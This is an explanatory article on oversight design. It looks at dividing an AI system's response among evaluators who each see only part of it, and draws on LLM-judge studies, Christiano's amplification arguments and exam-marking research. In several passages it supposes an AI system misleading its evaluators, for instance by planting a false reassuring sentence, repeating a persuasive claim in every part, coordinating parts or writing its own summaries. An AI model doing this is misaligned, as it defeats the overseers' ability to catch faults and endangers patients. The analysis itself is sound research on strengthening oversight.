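# Splitting an AI system's responses among several evaluators so that none sees the whole

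## What it means to give each evaluator only part of a response

An evaluator usually reads an AI system's whole response and gives a verdict. The evaluator can be a person, an organisation or, increasingly, another AI model. When a response is split among several evaluators, each receives only part of it, and a person or program combines their verdicts into one.

Splitting a response among evaluators is meant to address a weakness of having one evaluator read all of it. That evaluator is exposed to anything persuasive, false or merely impressive in the response, and if they err, the verdict is wrong. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one clinical error in each of 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, then asked six language models to judge each faulty record and its correct twin. When the error was a figure that contradicted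 the patient's chart, judges who saw the agent's actions and the chart data flagged the faulty records more often than the correct ones by about 63 percentage points. The gap shrank to 45 points when the judges could also read the agent's reasoning.

Persuasion works on model judges too. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had a model judge legal documents against professional checklists. Adding a memo that argued the documents complied raised the share of unmet requirements that the judge accepted as met from 0.33 to 0.51. Judgments can also be distorted without anyone intending it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a halo effect in models that grade essays, meaning that one impression influenced unrelated judgments. It found no credible evidence that this effect is larger than in trained human markers.

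### Terms

A *response*, written $r$, is everything the system produced for one task, whether an answer, a report, or a record of actions. Its *parts*, written $r_1$ to $r_m$, are pieces that can each be read on their own, such as a paragraph, a step, or one answer among several. The *view* of evaluator $i$, written $V_i$, is the set of parts the evaluator receives. A *full view* contains every part, and a *partial view* leaves some out. Two views *overlap* to the extent that they contain the same parts.

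Each evaluator returns a verdict $y_i$ after reading $V_i$. An *aggregation rule* $A$ turns the verdicts into one:

$$y = A(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The *integrator* is the person, body or program that receives the evaluators' verdicts and reaches an overall verdict. A common choice for $A$ is the *weakest-link rule*, under which the response fails if any part fails.

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation in much the same way, into a panel of evaluators, an instrument that yields each one's judgment of an artifact, and a map that compresses the judgments into a single signal. In that scheme, the whole panel judges the same artifact. Here $V_i$ varies from one evaluator to the next, which makes it harder for the map to combine their judgments. A majority vote makes much less sense when one voter read about a drug dose and another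 read about physiotherapy than when everyone judged the same thing.

### A treatment plan in thirteen parts

Suppose an AI system writes a thirteen-part treatment plan for a 74-year-old woman with a broken hip. Part 1 is a summary that includes the sentence "all doses take account of kidney function". Part 4 lists her blood test results, including an estimated creatinine clearance of 24 mL/min (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood). Part 11 prescribes immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, at the ordinary adult dose. The other parts cover topics such as her history, the operation, physiotherapy and discharge.

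Part 4 correctly reports the patient's clearance as 24 mL/min, though the figure is bad news about the patient. Part 11 also looks fine on its own, since its dose would suit many people. Together they are a mistake, because a prescribing rule in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) calls for a reduced dose of immediate-release tramadol in older adults whose clearance is below 30 mL/min. If part 4 had reported 52, the figure in one of that paper's test cases, the rule would not have applied and part 11 could have stayed the same. A fault that only a reader with both parts can see is a *cross-part fault*. Such faults are common in prescribing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RxEval*, point out that heparin and enoxaparin, two drugs against blood clots, share a standard classification code although only heparin is safe in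 severe kidney impairment.

In the first case, a single evaluator sees the whole response, so $V_1$ contains all thirteen parts. This evaluator can find the fault but may miss it. Chen and colleagues asked sixteen language models to choose prescriptions from detailed patient records, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set on 46.10% of the questions. Some errors were failures to use facts in the record. The study tested prescribing rather than checking prescriptions, but both depend on connecting a drug with a fact some pages away. The single evaluator may also believe the sentence in part 1, in which case the plan passes because no other evaluator checks it.

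If five evaluators each see the whole response and decide by majority, one careless reader no longer settles the outcome. The panel probably helps less against the sentence in part 1, because all five read it, and whatever makes it convincing to one is likely to work on the others. Ghafouri's six judges illustrate how little a panel can add. The best single judge separated faulty from correct records by 0.81, and the six together by about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to largely overlapping errors.

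In the final arrangement, four evaluators each see only some of the plan. The first sees parts 1 to 4, the second parts 5 to 7, the third parts 8 to 10, and the fourth parts 11 to 13. The evaluator who judges the tramadol never reads the reassuring sentence. The design is attractive because of the hope that a fragment is less likely to mislead its reader than the whole. But this evaluator also never learns the patient's kidney function. All four evaluators can judge their parts perfectly and approve, in which case the plan passes under any rule that accepts a unanimous yes, including the weakest-link rule and a majority vote. Adding part 4 to the last evaluator's view fixes this particular case, but whoever adds it must already know that parts 4 and 11 belong together.

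### Arrangements that are easy to confuse with it

Much recent work splits the questions about a response rather than the response itself. In what Akinwande and colleagues call sharding, each call to the judge model assesses a small group of requirements but receives the complete work. On one research-replication submission with 116 criteria, sharding gave Claude Opus 4.8 a Cohen's kappa of 0.789 with human experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A single call that handled all 116 criteria reached 0.604, and 0.598 when it had the same computing budget as the whole panel of sharded calls. The gain seems to come from making fewer decisions at once.

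In the notation above, though, $V_i = r$ for every one of those calls, so all of them still include any misleading passage. With the persuasive memo, sharding lowered the legal judge's rate of accepting unmet requirements only from 0.51 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the same sharded judge without the memo. These results are strong evidence for breaking up a long checklist, but almost no evidence about showing each evaluator only part of a response.

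Several methods related to sharding also divide the evaluation without necessarily dividing the response. *AIME* (Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) assigns six evaluators to six aspects of a computer program, such as syntax, logic and running time, and concatenates their comments. All six read the whole program. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges take one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI judges that actively carry out checks, sorts panels by their members' roles and by whether they work in sequence, in discussion or in parallel. Any of those panels could have full or partial views. It is also possible to divide both the criteria and the response, for example by giving one evaluator only part 11 and asking only about doses.

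Blinding removes information about where a response came from but leaves its content unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, hid model and vendor names from its three judges. It also withheld the cost per token, which would have revealed the vendor. Each judge still received the final answer, a digest of the complete transcript and access to the output files. The blinding was imperfect because the responses kept their writing style, which could hint at the model. If the treatment plan were blinded in this way, the evaluators would not know which system wrote it, but they would still read the sentence in part 1.

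An evaluator's view, meaning which pages of the plan they hold, is also separate from their depth of access, meaning how far they may look into the system that wrote it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a scale of access for outside auditors. It runs from black-box access, where the auditor can query a model and read its outputs, through grey-box access to some internals, to white-box access, which includes the model's activations and the ability to retrain it. They treat the information and the time that an auditor gets as separate matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to things like source code and training data, and notes that in practice developers decide how much access to grant. A hospital pharmacist with all thirteen parts of the plan has a full view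 even with no access to the model, while an auditor with white-box access might have only parts 8 to 10.

Partial views also arise by accident. The judging procedure in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) keeps only the first 600 characters of each tool result and cuts the middle out of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) examined judges that were not shown some of an agent's tool calls. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps without the missing calls and 20 with them. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the faulty steps without the calls, but it also flagged 23 of the 30 comparison steps, so its higher count is not evidence of better detection. The judges' answers did not identify the missing calls. Since an evaluator can evidently work from a partial view without reporting the gap, it seems right to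 call a split a design only when someone chose the views and recorded which evaluator had which parts.

### Hard cases

Suppose one model judges all thirteen parts, each in a fresh session containing only that part. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) does something like this with transcripts of simulated institutions. It cuts each run into segments for a model to judge and marks the run if any segment shows the problem, which is a weakest-link rule. The model resembles thirteen separate readers in that it judges part 11 without having part 1 present, but if it is wrong about tramadol, the same error is present in every session. For a related reason, *Transect* (2026), a software package for analysing AI agents' records, distinguishes repeated calls to one model from votes among several models. Repeated calls give evidence about the model's stability, and even a mixture of models is not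 guaranteed to make independent errors.

A human consultant who reviews one part of the plan every Monday for thirteen weeks is harder to classify. The first verdict rests on a partial view, but by the last, a consultant with a good memory has read the entire plan. It makes sense to define the view in week $t$ as everything received up to then. *An Abstract Formal Basis for Digital Crowds* (Slavkovik, Dennis and Fisher, 2014) builds this into a formal model of crowdsourced software testing. A tester may receive a new fragment only if the whole program cannot be deduced from that fragment plus the ones the tester already has. People forget, so it is less clear how much of the earlier material is still part of their view. A model's earlier text can be erased, but anything carried over from it still counts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise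 a judge's independence, so a model with last week's mark in its instructions is not really starting afresh.

An integrator who applies a rule to thirteen verdicts sees none of the response, while one who reads a summary of every part has a view that covers the whole response but loses much of the detail. In *JustDiag!* (2026), a system for diagnosing the causes of technical failures, one judge sees the final diagnosis with limited context, another sees a compressed account of the justification, and by default neither sees the full log. For the treatment plan, the wording of the summaries matters a great deal. The integrator could catch what all four evaluators missed if the summaries read "Kidney function poor" and "tramadol, ordinary dose", but not if they read "Blood tests reviewed" and "pain relief appropriate". If the AI system wrote the summaries itself, its reassuring sentence can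 still reach the integrator despite the division. An integrator who reads summaries is best treated as another evaluator with a condensed view of the whole response, and any account of such a design should state who wrote the summaries.

### Other motives, and the state of the evidence

Material can also be split to keep it confidential, which was the motive in Slavkovik and colleagues' model. *On Sharing Private Data with Multiple Non-Colluding Adversaries* (Rekatsinas, Deshpande and Machanavajjhala, 2013) gives the example of sending the fields of a medical prescription to different transcribers so that none can link a patient to a disease.

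The design has no settled name. Researchers use "sharding", "segmenting", "partitioning" and "microtasking", but each word also covers arrangements in which every evaluator reads everything. Few studies test the design directly. A direct test would use the same responses and comparable evaluators, show parts in one condition and whole responses in the other, and compare the combined verdicts with the truth. Ghafouri varies what judges see but does not divide a record among them. Akinwande and colleagues divide the requirements. The crowd-testing model of Slavkovik and colleagues has the closest structure. It splits a program into fragments and assigns three testers to each, and agreement between two of them decides the verdict on that fragment. However, the model is only a formal specification. Slavkovik and colleagues state the property it should have without working through a proof, and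 they report no trial with real testers. The model also counts the program as tested once every fragment has a verdict, so nobody checks whether the fragments work together.

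## Why a fragment may be less able to mislead its reader than the whole

Someone who reads a whole response can misjudge it even with plenty of time, money at stake and the internet to check it against. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer before and after questioning GPT-3.5 about it. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, but would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. They moved toward the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they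 put on it rose by a factor of about 2.2 in those cases, compared with about 4.5 when it was right.

The second experiment gave people a better chance of catching the model's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research left them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Half of the participants had a list of research questions written by the model, which did not help. They scored 73%, against 74% for the rest. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of those ten beat all 106 people in the main experiment, though ten people are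 too few to support a strong conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed by only one word, but the model's answer also explained the funeral phrase, the subject and the grammar. A reader could confirm most of that explanation without learning anything about the word that differed.

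A reader who saw only the claim about that word would not have all those confirmed details as a reason to trust it. Fragments might therefore mislead less, but the experiments did not test this, because everyone who saw an AI answer saw all of it. The errors were also mistakes by models from 2023, not attempts to deceive. Some of the bias probably came from knowing that the model was usually right. Dividing the response does not address this bias, and Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators may lean towards a claim before they start if they merely guess that a capable model would make it.

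### Failures that more readers can fix, and failures they cannot

Adding readers helps only if they do not all fail on the same responses. If each reader fails at random on 1% of responses, and the majority of three readers decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least two of them fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But if 1% of responses contain something that misleads everyone who reads it, the majority will be wrong about those responses however many people read them.

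Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, named these two problems separately. *Reliability amplification* means combining agents that fail rarely and at random into a group that fails even less often. His example of such an agent is a copy of himself who feels an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. *Security amplification* means combining agents that the same input would subvert into a group that is harder to subvert than any of its members. His example of such an input is a clever argument that would persuade any copy of him to sabotage the group's work.

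Shared failures matter more for AI systems than a figure like 1% suggests, because a system's responses are not random draws. If developers train a system to win its readers' approval, that training in effect searches for whatever wins it, and may find responses on which human judgment fails.

Splitting a response is an attempt at security amplification, but it reduces reliability. If each of the thirteen parts of the treatment plan has a single reader who fails at random 1% of the time, at least one reader will fail on about 12% of plans. So a split panel probably needs several readers for each part.

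### Does splitting make the pieces simpler?

Christiano's answer to shared failures is to keep every reader away from inputs that could cause one. He defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages after which a reader stops being honest and helpful. Attacks have some minimum complexity, $k_A$. A group can handle a complex question by repeatedly splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches questions of complexity $k_0$, which are too simple to split. If $k_0$ is below $k_A$, those last questions are too simple to contain an attack, so the group can keep splitting until no member faces one. If members who behave well separately also behave well together, the group can handle inputs that would subvert any one of them. A group built out of such groups should be harder still to subvert.

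The argument needs a measure of complexity. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random. Sometimes they type a random string, and sometimes they ask about something in their own life. Half the time they pick a random question and then choose one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that they end up with question $Q$. Its complexity is

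$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With base-2 logarithms, a question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. An attack is complex in this sense if a well-meaning person would hardly ever produce it by chance.

Suppose now that someone splits $Q$ into $N$ smaller questions, and that $Q'$ is one of them. Usually $Q'$ could have come from other questions too. "When did this happen?" comes up in asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, and also in asking whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Call all the possible originals $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ The random picker chooses a smaller question half the time, and each original offers $N$ of them, so

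$$\mu(Q') \geq \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

This guarantees that $Q'$ is simpler than $Q$ if $Q$ makes up less than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of the originals. With 16 smaller questions the limit is 1/32, or $2^{-5}$, so each one must discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

For example, suppose $Q$ has a complexity of 40 bits and 1,024 equally likely originals could have led to $Q'$. Their total probability is $2^{10} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-30}$, and dividing by 32 gives $2^{-35}$. So $Q'$ has a complexity of at most 35 bits, which makes it simpler than $Q$. With only eight possible originals, the upper limit would be 42 bits, so $Q'$ might not be simpler than $Q$.

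The paragraph on tramadol in the treatment plan would pass this test easily, since it could belong to a great many plans. A paragraph that retold the patient's whole history before naming the dose might not, because its reader could reconstruct much of the rest. So cutting a response into pages is not enough. A system that expected the division could repeat its most persuasive claim in every part, so that every evaluator would see it.

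Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. He also had a specific procedure for splitting, called meta-execution, in which each reader looks at small pieces and passes other material along unread. He later conceded this could not work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

A more basic difficulty is that some abilities may be lost entirely when the work is split. Wei Dai, one of the proposal's most persistent critics, gave the example of translation. Someone who learned French from thousands of sentences may be unable to write down what they know as rules, and can use it only when reading a sentence. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, much of that knowledge goes unused, and after enough splitting the group may do little better than looking up each word in a dictionary.

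Christiano accepts the loss. He would keep splitting the responses and let the group consult outside experts, whose answers it would treat with some caution. He also doubts that the loss is always as large as it looks. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters describe a picture to a judge who cannot see it. One debater says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, supports that by claiming that two lines meet at an angle, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are weak evidence, and a picture is a favourable case because the dispute can come down to one pixel.

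Dai answered that understanding what someone wants may be the same kind of skill as translation. Experts who read large pieces can themselves fall for an attack, and experts who read small pieces cannot use their expertise. His criticism won the largest award, $5,000, in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano's contest for the best evidence that his own approach was doomed.

The same worry seems reasonable for evaluation. A doctor may sense that a plan does not suit a patient before being able to say why, and may need to see the whole plan to sense it. A small result from Recchia and colleagues points this way. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break questions and answers into single facts, checked each fact by web search, and had the same model combine the results into a judgment. This procedure was no more accurate than asking a model the question. It kept only statements that a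 search could verify, so it would have dropped many judgments about how the facts relate to one another. Ought, a research organisation, tested splitting more directly by showing people single steps of an argument.

### Are small pieces too simple to mislead?

Even if splitting makes the pieces simpler, they must still be simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano guessed at that limit by estimating how many questions people could test. One person who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 in a year, and ten people get through 2 million. He supposed that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who drew questions at random, so a team's work could be equivalent to checking about $10^8$ random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on $10^8$ possible inputs to contain no attack and fairly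 unsafe with $10^{30}$, but did not know where between the two attacks would begin to appear. These are intuitions about a thoughtful, well-briefed person, and nobody has measured them.

Saunders calculates that the range from $10^8$ to $10^{30}$ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. He calls the use of such restricted readers *low-bandwidth oversight*. The restriction applies to answers from other readers as well as to the original input. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, may read as much of the input as time allows, and sees the results of any work they delegate.

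On this scale, nearly any practical way of dividing a response is high-bandwidth. Saunders's figures imply about 2.6 bits per word, so a 100-word paragraph of the treatment plan carries around 260 bits, while the upper figure of $10^{30}$ inputs is only about 100 bits. An evaluator who reads one such paragraph is far beyond the point at which Christiano felt unsafe. His argument may still support the weaker claim that shorter pieces leave less room for an attack, but it doesn't show that a paragraph is short enough.

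Limiting each reader to a dozen words would bring other problems. Saunders points out that if a reader has only a fixed, finite set of possible inputs, someone could record the reader's answer to each one and replace the reader with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could do a job should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth readers could do it. It is hard to imagine judging a treatment plan this way without first writing down most of what a good doctor knows.

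Even very short pieces may not be safe for every reader. Researchers have found that very short inputs can mislead AI models acting as judges. Under Christiano's measure, a short input cannot be very complex, because the random picker sometimes types random strings and would produce any given short one fairly often. For those judges, then, $k_A$ must be low, and there may be no gap between it and $k_0$. The best reply is that developers can at least search short inputs for attacks. Christiano would be surprised if a search found one that worked on a careful human overseer, and would try to strengthen the overseer if it did. The search would be much faster for a model, which can read a hundred million short inputs at far lower cost than people can. But the result would hold only for that model, so developers would have to repeat the search for each new judge.

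Christiano's problem also differs from the evaluator's in what counts as a successful attack. His attacks make a reader stop cooperating, whereas an evaluator only has to believe something false to give the wrong verdict. The sentence "all doses take account of kidney function" has seven words, or about 18 bits at the same rate. That is well inside the range Christiano considered safe, but the sentence could still get a dangerous plan approved. Splitting offers some protection, but only by keeping the false claim away from the decision it would distort, which works just as well if the parts are long. Whoever divides the response also has to put the claim and the tramadol in different views and keep them there.

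### Can harmless readers add up to a harmful group?

Even if every piece is safe to read and no reader is misled, the group can still reach a bad result. This is a central objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which includes replies from Christiano. Yudkowsky imagines a bureaucracy of good people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. If they carried out a large computation this way, their good character would not affect the result, because none of them would know what the computation was for.

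Christiano agrees that good members do not automatically make a good group, but he argues that groups go wrong for specific reasons, mainly when something in them pushes hard towards a goal that nobody checked. He hopes to start with members who do not push in that way and to combine them without introducing any new push. To show how easily this can fail, he describes a group that asks one member "What does the user want?" and another "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound innocent, but together they make the group pursue a description of the user's wishes that may be wrong. An evaluation could go wrong similarly if one evaluator listed what a good treatment plan contains and the others marked each part of a plan against the list. Even if they all marked carefully, any mistake in the list would affect all their verdicts.

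Someone could also steer the group on purpose. A commenter with the username eric_langlois argued that a system of limited readers who pass messages is probably flexible enough to carry out any computation, given the right input. An input might therefore direct the group towards a result that no reader would have approved, without subverting any reader. Attackers exploit ordinary software in a comparable way, by chaining together harmless fragments of a program's own code to do something harmful. One might hope that such inputs are rare or seldom work, but Saunders objected that readers with small views are also less able to notice them, so the system as a whole may lose the security that each reader gains. Christiano awarded the argument $3,000 and took it as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks.

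This objection is weaker against a simple evaluation panel than against the general problem-solving system Christiano had in mind. If each evaluator can answer only "pass" or "fail" and a fixed rule combines the answers, no input can make the panel run an arbitrary computation. The worst outcome is a wrong verdict, which is still serious when the panel is judging a treatment plan.

A fault that spans several parts is enough to cause a wrong verdict. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the same difficulty in studying the inside of a neural network. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, but the deception could lie in how they interact. The article concludes that the pieces must be harmless and unable to combine to produce a bad outcome. One way to meet these conditions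 is to look for pieces that are both simple and independent of one another.

The parts of an AI system's response usually don't meet that condition, because one system wrote them all and could write each one with the earlier ones in mind. A developer could have the system write each part in a separate session, without access to the others. That would make it harder for the system to coordinate the parts, but a treatment plan would be worse if its sections were written without regard to one another.

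Misleading content can also reach the integrator after the split, even if the evaluators write the summaries themselves, because an evaluator who believes a false claim may repeat it. Saunders worries about this in high-bandwidth oversight, where one corrupted reader can corrupt others and each additional reader is another chance for the corruption to start. Evaluators who are allowed to exchange messages can also pass false claims to each other.

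The natural solution is to restrict what evaluators may send. If each of the thirteen parts gets only a pass or a fail, the integrator can receive $2^{13}$, or 8,192, different reports, far fewer than $10^8$. Marks on a five-point scale allow about 1.2 billion, already more than $10^8$. A single free-text comment of forty words can take the total beyond $10^{30}$. Passes and fails are therefore by far the safest thing to send, but the integrator cannot use them to spot a fault that spans several parts.

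## How splitting limits one evaluator's bias: the evidence from examination marking

The dangers so far have come from the response, but evaluators also make errors. One doctor who reviews the treatment plan may be strict about everything, while another may like the first few pages so much that he reads the later ones less critically. If one person reads the whole plan, these habits affect the entire verdict, so giving four people a few pages each limits the effect of any one person's habits to those pages.

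Examination boards have split students' scripts among examiners on a large scale. In England, one examiner traditionally marked a student's entire script (*whole-script marking*), as well as the other scripts from the same school. Once boards began to scan scripts, they could send each question, or group of related questions, to a different examiner (*item-level marking*). *Quality of Marking* (2014), a review by England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, reports that by summer 2012 seven boards together were splitting 45% of their scripts into items.

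Item-level marking should limit the halo effect. An examiner who has just read a candidate's two excellent answers on rivers may be generous to the same candidate's vague third answer on cities. An examiner who sees only the answer on cities can't be influenced by the other two.

An examiner's general severity is easier to correct than a halo. A harsh examiner lowers all marks by a similar amount, so a board can re-mark a sample of the scripts to find the difference and add it back. A halo raises some students' marks and lowers others', so no single adjustment corrects them all.

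### How much splitting should help

Suppose a paper has $m$ questions, and the examiner's mark for each differs from the correct mark by an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Let $c$ be the correlation between the errors that one examiner makes on two questions in the same script. Severity makes $c$ positive, and so does a halo effect, in which the impression left by an early answer carries over to the marks for later ones.

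The error in the total mark is the sum of the $m$ errors. Its variance is the sum of their $m$ variances plus $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $cs^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{one examiner}) = ms^2 + m(m-1)cs^2 = ms^2\,(1+(m-1)c).$$

If a different examiner marks each question, and their errors are unrelated, the covariance terms disappear:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m \text{ examiners}) = ms^2.$$

On a paper with ten questions and $s=1$ mark, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 marks, if ten examiners mark one question each. With one examiner and $c=0.3$, it is $\sqrt{37}$, or about 6.1 marks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the single examiner's total will be wrong by more than six marks for about 32% of students, against 6% with ten examiners. Splitting helps less if $c$ is only 0.05, because the single examiner's standard deviation is then about 3.8 marks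 and only 12% of totals are wrong by more than six marks.

Pinot de Moira (2011), in *Why Item Mark?*, makes this argument for the exam board AQA. She plots the errors in a ten-question paper and a two-question paper, and concludes that item marking "will always provide more reliable script marks than whole paper marking". Her curves depend on the assumption, which she considers safe, that an examiner who is lenient on one question will tend to be lenient on others.

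"Always" is too strong, because the benefit of splitting depends on $c$. If $c$ is zero, the two variances are equal and splitting gains nothing. If $c$ is negative, a single examiner does better. With $c=-0.05$, for example, the single examiner's standard deviation falls to about 2.3 marks, against 3.2 for ten examiners. The value of $c$ could be negative if examiners who had been generous on one answer compensated by marking the next more harshly.

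The comparison also assumes that $s$ stays the same when examiners can no longer see the rest of the script. On a ten-question paper with $c=0.3$, the error variance on each question could more than triple before splitting stopped being worthwhile. With $c=0.05$, a 45% increase in the variance, equivalent to only a 20% increase in the typical error, would cancel the benefit. Another assumption is that different examiners' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if they all use the same faulty mark scheme.

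Examination marks are also unusual because they add up, so a harsh error on one question can offset a generous error on another. Under a weakest-link rule, nothing offsets a mistaken approval of the tramadol dose, and being too strict about the physiotherapy only adds a second error. The formula is therefore a good guide to evaluations that sum or average scores, but a poor one for those that fail a response for one serious fault.

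### What happened when examiners marked both ways

The most direct test is an experiment by Black and Curcin, which Ofqual summarises. Twelve examiners each marked the same 50 scripts twice, once as whole scripts and once item by item. Half started with whole scripts and half with items, so that practice would not favour either method.

In whole-script marking, the examiner's impression of a student from earlier answers seemed to influence the marks for later questions. Item-level marking removed this halo effect and also seemed to eliminate the largest differences between the grade a student received and the definitive grade. Differences this large are rare, but they badly damage public confidence in examinations.

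However, students were no more likely to receive the correct grade. The examiners gave very similar marks under both methods, and when they were harsh or lenient, it was usually on particular questions rather than across a whole script. This suggests that $c$ was small, in which case the formula predicts little benefit from splitting.

Another possible reason why removing the halo did not improve the grades is that a halo can pull marks towards the student's average, so the errors tend to cancel in the total. Suppose two answers deserve 8 and 4 marks, and an examiner who has decided that the student is average gives them 7 and 5. Both marks are wrong, but they still add up to the correct total of 12. Such a halo would do more harm in an evaluation meant to find which part of a response is faulty, because there the separate marks matter.

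Black and Curcin also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently students perform across the questions in a test. It was 0.752 for item-level marking and 0.795 for whole scripts. On a paper with ten questions of equal spread, these figures would correspond to average correlations between questions of about 0.23 and 0.28. A halo raises alpha because it leads to the same students getting high marks on every question. The higher figure could therefore be a symptom of the halo rather than evidence of better marking, although Ofqual takes it as a sign that examiners may be slightly more consistent when they mark whole scripts. Similarly, item marking might narrow the spread of total marks and make it harder to tell students apart, but in Pinot de Moira's view any spread lost this way was only error.

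In a second study, AQA's *Gains in marking reliability from item-level marking* (2013), Christopher Wheadon and Anne Pinot de Moira used marks from two A-level geography papers that switched from whole-script to item-level marking and then back over three years. They found that item-level marking was substantially more reliable for the highest-performing students.

The return to whole scripts makes this study more convincing, because a steady improvement in marking over the years would not have reversed. The cause of the gains is less clear. They did not appear to be related to any characteristics of a school's entry, although exam boards had suggested to Ofqual that an examiner who marks a whole school stretches the marks to fill the available range, which would pull down some students at very strong schools.

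On-screen marking at AQA also meant that examiners no longer knew a student's name or school. For short questions, the board mixed in answers that a senior examiner had already marked. Examiners who marked too many of these incorrectly had to stop until they had discussed the problem. These changes could improve marking even if each script stayed whole. The check with pre-marked answers is also worth copying when dividing AI responses among evaluators, who could be given some parts with known faults.

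Pearson Edexcel's trials have a similar problem. In 2003 and 2004 the board had pairs of examiners mark English papers for GCSEs, the examinations that students in England usually take at 16. All the on-screen marking was by item and all the marking on paper was by whole script, so the trials cannot separate the effect of the screen from the effect of splitting. Ofqual reports these correlations between the two examiners' marks:

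| Trial | Level of paper | On paper, whole script | On screen, by item |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2003 | Foundation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2003 | Higher | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 2004 | Foundation | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2004 | Higher | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Item-level marking did better in three of the four comparisons, although in 2004 the board used the two methods on papers from different examinations. In mathematics, which the board tested in 2003, pairs of examiners agreed closely under both methods. This fits the formula, since splitting cannot remove much error when $s$ is already small.

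Ofqual concluded that item-level marking seemed at least as reliable as whole-script marking, and probably more reliable under some conditions, but that the evidence was limited. A newer direct comparison is hard to find. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, explore other ways of using several markers: comparing essays in pairs, ranking them, and assigning each one only a level. These methods have several markers judge the same essay, whereas item-level marking divides a script among them.

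### What examiners lose without the rest of the script

Suppose a student calculates a speed as 12 metres per second when it should be 15, then correctly uses 12 to work out how long a journey takes. An examiner who sees both answers can give *follow-through marks* for the second because the method was right, but an examiner who sees only the second may mark it wrong.

The examiners in Black and Curcin's experiment raised this point and also gave broader arguments for marking whole scripts. They felt that they understood a student better after reading everything, and that they could mark more fairly overall by being generous on one doubtful answer and stricter on another. These are weaker reasons than follow-through. The earlier wrong speed is evidence about the later answer, but a general sense that the student is capable may just be the halo effect. Compensating between questions helps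 only if the examiner has judged the student correctly.

The examiners found item-level marking faster, and thought they learned the mark scheme more quickly than when marking whole scripts. But they also found it more boring, and worried that boredom would lead to lapses of attention. Exam boards told Ofqual that examiners who mark large batches of one question become more reliable as they get to know the full range of answers, though Ofqual knew of no empirical evidence for this.

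AQA keeps follow-through marks by sending related questions to the same examiner. Pinot de Moira explains that the system "clips" these questions together and separates the rest. One student's answer may still influence the next student's mark, but because each examiner receives items in random order, this does not consistently favour or harm any one script. Boards can also match questions to expertise, for instance by giving short factual questions to general markers and long essays to subject specialists. For the treatment plan, that would mean clipping the blood tests to the tramadol prescription and sending both to a pharmacist.

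However, clipping is easier with examinations than with AI responses. The people who write an exam decide which questions depend on one another, and every student answers the same questions. An AI system that writes a treatment plan decides what goes in each part, and can make the parts depend on one another in ways nobody planned.

### Whether model judges have the same biases

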